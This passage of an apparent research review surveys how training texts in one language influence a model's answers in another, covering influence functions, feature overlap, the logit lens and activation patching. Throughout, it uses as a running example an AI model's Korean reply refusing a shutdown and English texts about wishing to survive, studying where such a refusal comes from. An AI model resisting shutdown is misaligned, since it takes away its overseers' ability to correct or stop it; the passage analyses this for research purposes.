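If the middle layers depend least on exact English wording, English texts should influence Korean answers mainly there. The layer results fit this expectation but don't test it, because they cover English queries and the Mandarin translation task, not the Korean and Turkish versions. They also suggest why a text's influence on an answer about a simple fact might weaken when the query is translated. In English, most of the influence on the water query comes from layers close to the output, where the exact next word matters most, and translation changes that word.

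### What a translation pair contributes

The prompt of the Mandarin query is an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion is the same paragraph in Mandarin. Most of the 100 most influential texts consist of English statements followed by their Mandarin translations, and few put the Mandarin first.

Grosse and colleagues varied one of the top texts, a series of sentences about a singer's career. Its influence score was 0.116 when each English sentence came before its Mandarin translation, 0.030 when the order was reversed, and 0.020 with the Mandarin sentences alone. They report that reversing the order generally cut the influence at least tenfold, but in this example it fell about fourfold. Subtracting the Mandarin-only score helps to reconcile the two figures, because it leaves 0.096 with English first and 0.010 with the order reversed, a nearly tenfold difference.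 The subtraction is rough, because removing the English also changes the model's activity on the remaining Mandarin.

The singer has nothing to do with the dog, so shared subject matter can't explain the high score. The text and the query share the task of translating English into Mandarin, along with some everyday words. The influence of a translation pair can therefore extend well beyond the sentences it translates.

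Reversing the order of a pair removes almost all of its advantage over plain Mandarin, which suggests that the score mainly reflects practice in producing Mandarin after reading English. If the pair strengthened a link that the model could use in both directions, the order would make little difference.

This makes translation pairs a strong influence on translation, but it is weaker evidence about the Korean shutdown reply, which involves no translating. The English texts about Hal and the desert contain no Korean. Translation pairs might have made it possible for these texts to influence the Korean reply, by giving English and Korean similar representations earlier in training, but the scores would probably not reflect that. Researchers have to train models with and without the pairs to measure this effect.

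### Ranking examples from five languages together

Choenni and colleagues ranked training examples from different languages together, though they studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They used XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, which produces a representation of a text instead of continuing it. They put a small classifier on top and trained the whole model on three tasks, using 2,000 examples per language in five languages for each task.

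The researchers scored the training examples with TracIn, which compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of a test item at several points during training and adds up the results, without correcting for curvature. They compared only the directions of the gradients, because examples with unusually large gradients would otherwise have dominated every ranking. For each task, they took 25 test items per language that the model had classified correctly and examined the 100 most influential training examples for each item.

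| Task | Languages | Same examples in every language? | Influential foreign examples that translate an influential example in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | English, French, German, Russian, Spanish | Yes | 58–62% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | English, French, German, Korean, Spanish | Yes | 31% for Korean, 43–46% for the others |
| Is a product review positive? | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish | No | Does not apply |

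Test items were generally influenced most by training examples in their own language, but the 100 most influential examples also included many in other languages. The product reviews are informative because customers wrote them separately in each language, so the training set did not consist of translations. The share of influence from the test language was about ten percentage points higher for the reviews than for the other two tasks, but a substantial share still came from other languages.

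A shortage of data in the test language doesn't explain this either. In the paraphrase task, the researchers doubled the data for each language in turn. For every language except Korean, more than half of the top examples still came from the other four.

The last column of the table counts translations of other training examples, not of the test item. In the inference task, most of the influential examples from other languages repeated content that was already influential in the test language, which Choenni and colleagues call reinforcement. In the paraphrase task, most did not, so the data from other languages seem to have added something new. These figures don't show whether a translation of the test item would have ranked first.

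For one Spanish test item, the three most influential training examples were all in other languages. The item is two sentences that list the same professional societies in a different order, and the right answer is that they are paraphrases. The training examples were a German pair about the languages a person speaks, an English pair about a festival's sponsors, and the French translation of the English pair. None is a translation of the test item or shares its subject, but all of them reorder a list. They seem to have influenced the answer through the relation between their sentences rather than through matching content. However, all four pairs are also comma-separated lists in the Latin alphabet, so their form may explain some of the influence.

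Surface overlap is easier to see in Korean. Korean examples made up about 13 per cent of the top examples for the other languages in the paraphrase task, compared with 20 per cent under an equal split. Only about 11 per cent of those Korean examples, or one or two in each top 100, were entirely in Korean script. The rest contained other text, such as personal names in Latin letters. The researchers suggest that this mixing may explain the cross-lingual match. Korean examples were also the largest source of negative influence for every test language.

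#### How reliance changed during training

TracIn gives a separate score for each epoch, or pass through the data, so the researchers could track the balance between languages during training. In both tasks with translated data, the model began to rely less on examples in the test item's own language and more on examples in other languages after the second epoch. Gradients shrink as the model learns the examples, but this alone can't explain the change because the comparison ignored gradient length.

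The ranking also depended on what other data the model had. When the researchers retrained the paraphrase model without any Korean, its accuracy on Korean was 74 per cent. Only 5 per cent of its top examples for Korean items were translations of the Korean examples that had been influential before, and only 4 per cent of the foreign examples that had been influential earlier were influential again. When they left out Spanish instead, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. The influence of an English example on a Korean answer can therefore change when other Korean data are present.

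Training data probably influences answers across languages more easily in classification than in text generation. The label "paraphrase" is the same output for a Korean sentence pair and a German one, whereas written replies in different languages use different tokens, which hinders influence between them. Choenni and colleagues also suspect that models share less between languages when generating text. XLM-R had already seen many languages in pretraining, and the scores don't separate what fine-tuning added from the existing alignment.

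### Texts that show a method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a form of abstraction in mathematics. They used the same family of influence estimates as Grosse and colleagues on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

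For the reasoning questions, the smaller model had to do two-step arithmetic, the larger one had to solve linear equations, and both had to calculate slopes. Answers of different lengths contain different amounts of information, so the researchers divided each score by the model's total loss on the answer.

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another problem of the same type with different numbers. Factual questions did not show this pattern, and each drew on a mostly separate set of documents. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a reasoning question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. For most slope problems, the 100 or so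 most influential documents included several that set out the method in code or mathematics.

A document that shows how to calculate a slope can thus influence the answer to a problem whose numbers it doesn't contain, much as the lighthouse story might influence the shutdown reply. However, these correlations don't compare languages. Extending them to Korean would be difficult because code and formulas look much the same in Korean and English text. Ruis and colleagues found that code was heavily over-represented among the most influential documents for reasoning. If an English document with a formula influenced the answer to a Korean slope problem, the shared notation might be enough to explain it. A document that explains the method in words would make a better test.

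### How reliable the scores are

None of these three studies covers a current model, and their checks on the scores are narrower than their findings. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with a direct calculation of the proximal Bregman response function, the quantity that the formula approximates, rather than with the results of retraining. For language models, they did this with five English queries on the 810-million-parameter model, where EK-FAC clearly outperformed plain gradient products. Influence across languages was close to zero in that model. It was strongest in the 52-billion-parameter model, for which they needed a further approximation to save memory.

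Retraining experiments give some support to influence scores in fine-tuning. When Ruis and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model without the most influential documents in its fine-tuning data, its accuracy fell by more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. Choenni and colleagues found that their paraphrase model became less confident in its correct answers after they removed the most influential examples, though the effect levelled off at around 100 examples. Both results indicate that high-scoring examples matter as a group, but they don't show whether any one example matters because of translation alignment or abstraction.

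Sindlinger and colleagues tested this more directly, in pretraining, with English-only GPT-2-type models. They removed sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, from the training data. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, and kept the test items that only the full model got right. The removed sentences presumably taught the full model those answers, so the researchers checked whether influence scores identified those sentences.

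On average, they mostly did. Sentences with the property usually had higher scores than the rest of the data. The ten highest-ranked sentences were a less certain guide, and the results varied widely by property:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Questions of the type "Which girls ran?" | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | 51% |
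| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

For reflexives, a simple search for matching words found the relevant sentences every time, while the best influence method found them 30 per cent of the time. For facts and two of the other constructions, influence scores did better than the word search.

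Most of the sentences without the property were still related to the test item in some way. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself" because both link a pronoun to "the boy". Similarly, in the shutdown results, a text may rank high because it supports part of the reply, such as a first-person refusal or a polite expression of regret, and a reader looking for a survival theme may then find one in it.

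Influence scores across languages are harder to interpret for facts. With K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Many names are spelled the same in several languages, as "Paris" is in English and Turkish. An English sentence that mentions Paris but not France could therefore score highly on a Turkish question about the French capital, even without translation or a shared representation of the fact.

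Results also depend on the attribution method. Of the three methods Sindlinger and colleagues compared, K-FAC was the most consistent, and gradient similarity without a curvature correction was the weakest. TracIn, which was used for the XLM-R fine-tuning results, also omits this correction. The comparison doesn't transfer directly, because TracIn adds up scores from several stages of training, and earlier work on fine-tuning often found little difference between methods with and without the correction. Still, the percentages for individual languages deserve less confidence than the broad finding that languages share data.

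Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. Ranking by the correct sentence alone was not good enough for reflexives and for words like "anymore". The Korean and Turkish scores for the shutdown exchange have the same weakness, because they measure only influence on the refusal. A researcher could easily improve the Korean scores by subtracting each English text's influence on a Korean reply that accepts the shutdown in otherwise similar words. This would largely cancel out the effect of texts that merely make polite Korean dialogue more probable, and texts that favour refusal in particular would stand out.

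Filtering would be harder to repeat for this exchange. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that they expected specific sentences to teach, and even then, removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. They also trained each model only once, and influence scores can change between training runs. A wish to go on existing appears in novels, news stories and accounts of illness, and a filter is unlikely to catch every instance. Adding texts is more practical than removing them. Researchers could train a model on new English material and measure how its Korean answers change.

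## Observing how much of a model's internals is shared between languages

Researchers also look for connections between languages by giving a model a text and its translation and comparing the internal activity they produce. In most multilingual models examined this way, the activity is more similar than it is for unrelated texts, usually most clearly in the middle layers. Some of the similarity remains when the translation is also reworded, so it doesn't depend entirely on matching set phrases with their counterparts. But these comparisons measure only activity, and the influence of training data also depends on whether training on the two texts would correct the model in similar directions.

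### Sentence pairs and their baseline

The simplest measurement is the cosine similarity between a model's vectors for a sentence and for its translation at the same layer. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed it for 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, using the vector at the last token of each sentence. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on data with no dominant language.

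The raw similarities were high, as they often are even for unrelated texts, so Wu and colleagues subtracted each layer's average similarity between sentences with different meanings. Translations still scored above this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, and the pattern held for BLOOM too. The subtraction discounts activity that most texts share, as the inverse curvature does in the influence formula. The comparison also uses the model's own coordinates, as influence requires.

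A random sentence is an easy baseline to beat because it usually differs from the original in subject, names and numbers as well as in what it says. A model could therefore score well by recognising only the subject. For the shutdown exchange, a harder baseline would be a Korean dialogue in which the assistant accepts the shutdown in otherwise similar words. If the English refusal were no closer to the Korean refusal than to the Korean acceptance, the similarity would reflect only the subject.

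Wu and colleagues came closer to testing abstraction by using arithmetic. They compared expressions in numerals, such as "5+3", with expressions in English words. Exact translations ("five plus three") had high similarity, but expressions with the same value and different numbers, such as "two plus six", also scored higher than expressions with a different value. Translation alone wouldn't match these, because they aren't translations of each other. However, expressions with equal values often contain the same or neighbouring numbers, as "45+3" and "forty-six plus two" do, which may account for some of the similarity.

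### Counting shared features

Lindsey and colleagues counted the features that two texts both activated in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Unlike a cosine similarity, shared features can show what the texts have in common. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a type of substitute for a model's multilayer perceptrons that they also use for attribution graphs.

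The texts were paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each layer and pair of languages, the researchers recorded the set $A$ of features active anywhere in one version and the set $B$ active anywhere in the other. They then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

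This score is the intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index. If each version activates 100 features and the two share 50, the union contains 150 features and the score is 50/150, or 0.33. As a baseline, the researchers computed the score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more language-agnostic. This fits the idea that the first layers mostly assemble tokens into words and the last ones turn the result back into tokens. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

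The improvement was especially notable for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. Surface overlap doesn't easily explain this, because it should help most where languages share an alphabet, as English and French do. The result therefore supports the view that larger models connect languages through something other than shared tokens. It also parallels the finding that cross-lingual influence grows with model size. But the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size.

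Intersection over union ignores how strongly and where each feature is active. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could activate nearly the same set of features. A high score therefore shows that two texts activate many of the same concepts, but not that the model relates those concepts in the same way.

#### Why longer texts overlap more

In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported, as a preliminary result, that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text.

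The researchers considered two explanations for the increase. It might be an artefact of features unrelated to meaning, such as features for position in the text or weak activations that occur by accident. Or the model might build a fuller representation as it reads, and this representation might be more similar across languages.

To decide between the two explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so an artefact of length should affect both equally, but the last sentences overlapped more. When they compared unrelated sentences, the first sentences overlapped more than the last. Features that any two texts share therefore don't seem to become more common later in a paragraph, and Jermyn and Gurnee favour the second explanation.

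Comparing sentences of equal length removes the effect of text length from the test, but doesn't show how much that effect contributed to the original increase for whole paragraphs. A feature counts as active if it responds to even one token, so it is more likely to be active in a longer text. Suppose a feature responds to 1 per cent of tokens, whatever the subject. It would be active in about 10 per cent of 10-token texts and 95 per cent of 300-token texts, so almost any two long texts would share it. Subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts of the same length would help to separate this effect from the rest of the increase.

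### Reading intermediate layers as words

The logit lens shows which word an intermediate layer is closest to producing. Normally, only the final layer's vector passes through the readout. The logit lens applies the readout to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used this method on the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7 per cent of their training data and Chinese 0.13 per cent, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English and wrote prompts with one obvious next word. In one task, the model had to translate a French, German or Russian word into Chinese after seeing four examples. In the others, it had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

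When the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the intermediate layers gave the English word "flower", and the final layer gave the correct Chinese word. The translation and gap-filling tasks showed the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined, and that of the Chinese word overtook it towards the end. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

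Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as operating in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They prefer this to the interpretation that the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back. As evidence, they measured how much of an intermediate vector points in directions that affect the token scores. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this measure stayed at around 20 per cent of the level for the output tokens' own vectors until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30 per cent. Much of the information in the middle layers therefore has no effect on the logit lens. This information may include the context and the language in which the model has to answer.

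The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, also exaggerates small preferences. Suppose a language-neutral vector for the concept of a flower gives the English word a score of 12 and the Chinese word a score of 8. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so the English word is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the Chinese word. The logit lens would show almost only English, even though the vector resembles both words.

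Training a more accurate lens wouldn't solve this problem. The tuned lens, for example, learns to convert the state at each intermediate layer into the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues point out that it would learn to turn an English-like state into the Chinese word the model eventually produces, which would hide the state they wanted to observe.

### Whether models "think in English"

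Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a stronger claim, that models make decisions about meaning in a space centred on English. Instead of prompts with one correct word, they had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, where shared spellings can't confuse the count as they can in Dutch or French, the results were:

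| Model | Languages in its training data, as Schut and colleagues list them | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first in the intermediate layers, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English, but "du" and "le" did not. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb.

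These counts don't rule out Wendler and colleagues' interpretation, because a language-neutral concept that lies closest to English words would also show up as English. Schut and colleagues also argue from steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity to change its output. Vectors built from English text worked better than vectors built from text in the output language, which they argue would not happen if the model's representation space were equally suited to all languages.

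Models trained on different mixes of languages test more directly whether English has a special role. Wu and colleagues found the familiar pattern in Llama-3 on ordinary Chinese text from Wikipedia. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the intermediate vectors were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. The pattern reversed in the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, where the logit lens decoded intermediate layers as Chinese when the model processed English text. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

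BLOOM is the most informative case, because its representations of translated sentences were still more alike than those of unrelated sentences. A model can therefore share representations between languages without those representations resembling the words of any one language, so I doubt that "thinking in English" is a good description of multilingual models in general. It may fairly summarize what the logit lens shows in models trained mainly on English.

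Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate position on Claude 3.5 Haiku, concluding that its representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. When the model completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", the features for the operation and the answer are multilingual, but those for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English output than on outputs in other languages. Other languages rely more on additional features for saying the word in that language. An English quotation mark seems to promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it.

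It matters little for cross-lingual influence whether the shared directions count as English or as neutral. If English and Korean text produce similar activity, the inner product is large either way. The finding about prepositions and articles implies that an English text may influence a Korean answer more through content words than through grammar. The logit lens can't confirm this, because it shows only the part of the activity that resembles output tokens.

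### How far the training mix decides

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied English's share of the data from 20 per cent (an equal share) to 90 per cent. They trained four 12-layer models, with about 178 million parameters each, on web text, and four 4-layer models, with about 69 million parameters each, on translated children's stories. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal shares of the other four languages, with no English. They built the vocabulary from equal amounts of text in all five languages so that its word fragments would not favour English.

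They then trained transcoders on the models and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l(f)$ is the proportion of the sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H(f)=-\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

which the researchers scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. A feature divided equally between two languages would score about 0.43.

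In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the proportion of English. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore require neither a dominant language nor English.

The training mix affected how close the other languages were to English. As the proportion of English rose, the overlap between their language-specific features and the English ones increased from 77 to 84 per cent. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89 per cent. When English was dominant, it also had fewer features that were active on a large proportion of its tokens, which fits Lindsey and colleagues' description of English as a default that needs less explicit marking. The training mix thus seems to determine which language the shared space is biased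 towards, more than whether a shared space exists.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a property of the architecture. Their results don't fully support this, because the 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, and every model learned several languages with one vocabulary. The score also doesn't compare texts with their translations, so a feature that responds only to commas could receive a perfect score if it were equally active in all five languages. The attribution graphs provide better evidence about meaning, because they show multilingual groups of features in the middle layers on specific prompts, such as lists of the seasons. Circuits for articles and similar words remained mostly language-specific, consistent with what Schut and colleagues found with the logit lens.

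The degree of sharing also changes during training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed three multilingual models through pretraining and describe a shift from language-specific to shared neurons. An English text might therefore have little effect on a model's Korean early in training and more later. Similarly, XLM-R relied more on examples in other languages after its second pass through the fine-tuning data.

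### English and Mandarin in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, found less sharing, and no steady growth with size. They grouped the activity vectors of individual tokens into clusters, which can capture concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. After finding clusters in a mixture of English and Mandarin text, they gave each model 5,000 English sentences and their Mandarin translations. For each sentence, they calculated the proportion $p_c$ of its total cluster membership that belonged to each cluster $c$. For each pair, they then added up the smaller of the two proportions:

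$$\text{shared mass}=\sum_c \min(p_{\text{en},c},\,p_{\text{zh},c})$$

The result is 1 if the two sentences are distributed over the clusters in the same way and 0 if they share no clusters. As a control, the researchers shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times at each layer and repeated the calculation. The table gives averages over all layers, followed by the largest difference at any one layer.

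| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference | Largest difference at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, shows why the control is necessary. Its raw score of 0.141 is not far below Llama's 0.176, but it scores nearly as high on unrelated sentences. Even in Qwen3-4B, which has the largest difference between translations and shuffled pairs, the shuffled pairs score 80 per cent as high.

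Within the Qwen family, the difference gets smaller as the models get larger. The larger models' raw scores are higher than the smallest model's or about the same, so a comparison without the shuffled pairs would miss the decline. This decline is at odds with the growth in sharing that Lindsey and colleagues observed between two Claude models. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) offers one hypothesis that would fit a decline. Under this hypothesis, large models have more language-specific neurons in their hidden layers and may therefore rely more on separate spaces for each language, which would limit the transfer of knowledge between languages.

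The measurement may also contribute to the decline. The clusters generally covered about 65 per cent of tokens in the early layers but only about 40 per cent in the later ones, so the method may miss more of what the languages share there. This could also help explain why the largest differences occurred early, at layer 2 in Llama and layers 7, 8 and 10 in the three Qwen models, counting from 0. Specht and colleagues had a language model label the shared clusters, and those labelled semantic were prominent in the early layers. But much of the difference came from unlabelled clusters, so it may partly reflect punctuation and sentence structure.

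### Paraphrase as well as translation

A text and its translation usually share the same structure and order of points, so comparing them can't show whether a model has abstracted the meaning or only aligned the translations. Rewording the text is a better test, because a representation that doesn't depend on wording should stay the same. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other changes its tokens but not its language, wording or meaning.

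Karne took 300 English sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. A language model reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne then measured the overlap of active features in Gemma-3-27B at the last token of each sentence. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, describe the model's activity using only a few active features at a time. The table gives the average intersection over union across all 62 layers.

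| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

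An English sentence and a reworded Russian version overlap three times as much as unrelated sentences in the same two languages. The overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the best evidence for abstraction among the feature measurements, because neither common words nor a close translation can account for most of the overlap. Numerals might account for a little of it, since they can be the same in both versions.

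Wording still matters a good deal, since even within English a paraphrase shares only 0.63 of the combined features with the original. This figure would be easier to interpret next to the overlap between unrelated English sentences, which may be fairly high because both are in English. Comparing the English sentence with both the original Russian translation and its paraphrase would also show how much rewording reduces the overlap when the language has changed too. The Serbian and Russian comparison can't show this because the two languages are closely related.

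Paraphrasing is also a limited test of abstraction, because a paraphrase makes the same statement in other words. The story of the lighthouse keeper shares a theme with the shutdown exchange but makes a different statement. A model could pass Karne's test by representing synonyms similarly and still have nothing that connects the story to the exchange.

#### When a feature's label stops applying

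Researchers usually learn what a feature represents from a short label, which a language model writes from the texts that activate the feature most. A label such as "diseases and conditions" implies that the feature will respond to diseases in any language. Karne tested this on features whose labels described content and that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase.

At layer 16, these features failed to respond to 14.8 per cent of English paraphrases and 21.0 per cent of Serbian versions. At layer 53, the figure was lower for English, at 7.3 per cent, but higher for Serbian, at 30.1 per cent. The features at that layer missed 25.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6 per cent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script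 Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

English and Russian had an advantage, because Karne had selected the features because they responded to those languages. This can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, since Karne used neither script to select them. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms most common in training data. Russian accounts for roughly 6 to 7 per cent of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent, and Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic.

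A feature that researchers label "pleading to survive" after reading English examples might therefore not activate on the Korean shutdown exchange. That wouldn't prove that the model had failed to represent the theme because, as Karne notes, a more general feature may be active instead. Researchers would have to check the feature on the Korean text and see which other features are active.

### Active features and used features

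A feature can be active in several languages without helping to produce the answer in all of them. Lindsey and colleagues studied prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The feature groups they classed as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those appeared in all three pruned attribution graphs, which keep the features with the most effect on the output.

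The graphs are not conclusive either, because they describe the transcoder's approximation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. To establish that the model uses a shared feature, researchers have to alter that feature and see whether the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did for these prompts.

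However, training on one language can affect another through a feature the model doesn't use yet. A weight that is currently zero can still have a gradient, so training can change it. Suppose a direction is active for both English and Korean text, but the next matrix gives it zero weight. Removing that activity wouldn't change the Korean answer, but training on an English text could make the weight non-zero, which would then affect Korean predictions as well.

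## Altering internals to test whether shared representations do the work

When researchers change a multilingual model's internal activity partway through a computation, the answer usually changes as expected if the languages share representations. For example, transferring the meaning of a German word can make the model produce the Chinese translation, and features for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt, also work in French. Transferring a word's meaning only requires the model to match the word with its translations. Transferring an operation or a grammatical property is better evidence of abstraction, because the same change has to work on many different words.

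### Two ways to intervene

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another run of the same model. The researcher chooses a source prompt and a target prompt with different answers, runs the model on the source prompt, and saves the vector at one token position after one layer. The researcher then runs the model on the target prompt, replaces its vector at the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now gives the source prompt's answer, the saved vector contained the information that separates the two answers, and the later layers used it. Repeating this at every layer shows where that information enters.

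Feature substitution makes a narrower change. A transcoder or sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features. The researcher then suppresses some of them, adds others that were active on a different prompt, and leaves the rest alone.

Both methods test whether the answer depends on the shared activity, which feature overlap alone cannot show. For example, if a French answer came from separate French features, replacing a shared feature for smallness would not change the answer.

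Interventions are limited because they can push a model into states that no ordinary text produces. A successful change shows that the model can use the altered activity, but the model may normally also reach its answer in another way.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues substituted parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it completed the English, French and Chinese prompts asking for the opposite of "small". Their attribution graphs suggested that the operation, the operand and the output language were handled separately, so they tried to change each one without changing the others.

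| Part changed | Features replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size features in early layers, at the word "small" | Heat features from an English prompt with "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
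| Language | Language features in the first few layers, at the end of the prompt | Features for a different language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The operand change is the easiest to explain by translation alignment. If the model represents "hot" and its Chinese equivalent similarly, heat features from an English prompt should work in a Chinese one.

The effect of changing the operation is harder to explain as matching translated words. Such matching might pair "opposite" with "contraire", but it couldn't find a word's opposite. Synonym features taken from an English prompt still worked on the French and Chinese words for "small", which fits a single component performing the operation in any language. This doesn't show which texts taught the model the operation, and it may have learned it mainly from English.

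Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activity in the English synonym prompt. The answer switched at about four times that activity, and at normal strength it would not have changed. One possible reason is that the features capture only part of the signal. The word "opposite" is still in the prompt, and the antonym features work partly by changing where the model directs its attention, which the attribution graphs can't trace. The switch came at a similar strength in all three languages, which is evidence against the features being specific to English and only weakly affecting the other two.

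The researchers also replaced features in groups, and only 10 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups had appeared in all three pruned graphs. A few shared features might therefore produce most of the effect, while others matter in only one language. Replacing features one at a time would help test this. The experiment also covers only one adjective, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs drawn from a biased sample.

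### Moving a word from one translation to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. Each prompt gave five single-word translations as examples, then a new word to translate. In the first experiment, on the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B, the source prompts were for translating German to Italian and the target prompts for French to Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time.

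Suppose the source word is "book" and the target word is "lemon". The most probable answer depended on the layer:

| Layer patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range of layers, the copied vector specified Italian as the output language but did not yet contain the word to translate, so the later layers took "lemon" from the target prompt and expressed it in Italian. The model seems to determine the output language before the concept.

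This result has two possible explanations. The model might represent BOOK (capitals mark the concept) independently of language and then express it in Italian. Or it might represent a specifically German version of the concept and use a separate procedure to translate German into Italian. The second explanation would require a procedure for every pair of languages.

#### Why the researchers averaged over languages

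To separate these explanations, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated. They averaged vectors for the same concept from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and five different output languages. They then put the average into a prompt for translating a different word from French to Chinese. They patched the chosen layer and every later one, because information passes from the word's position to the end of the prompt over several layers.

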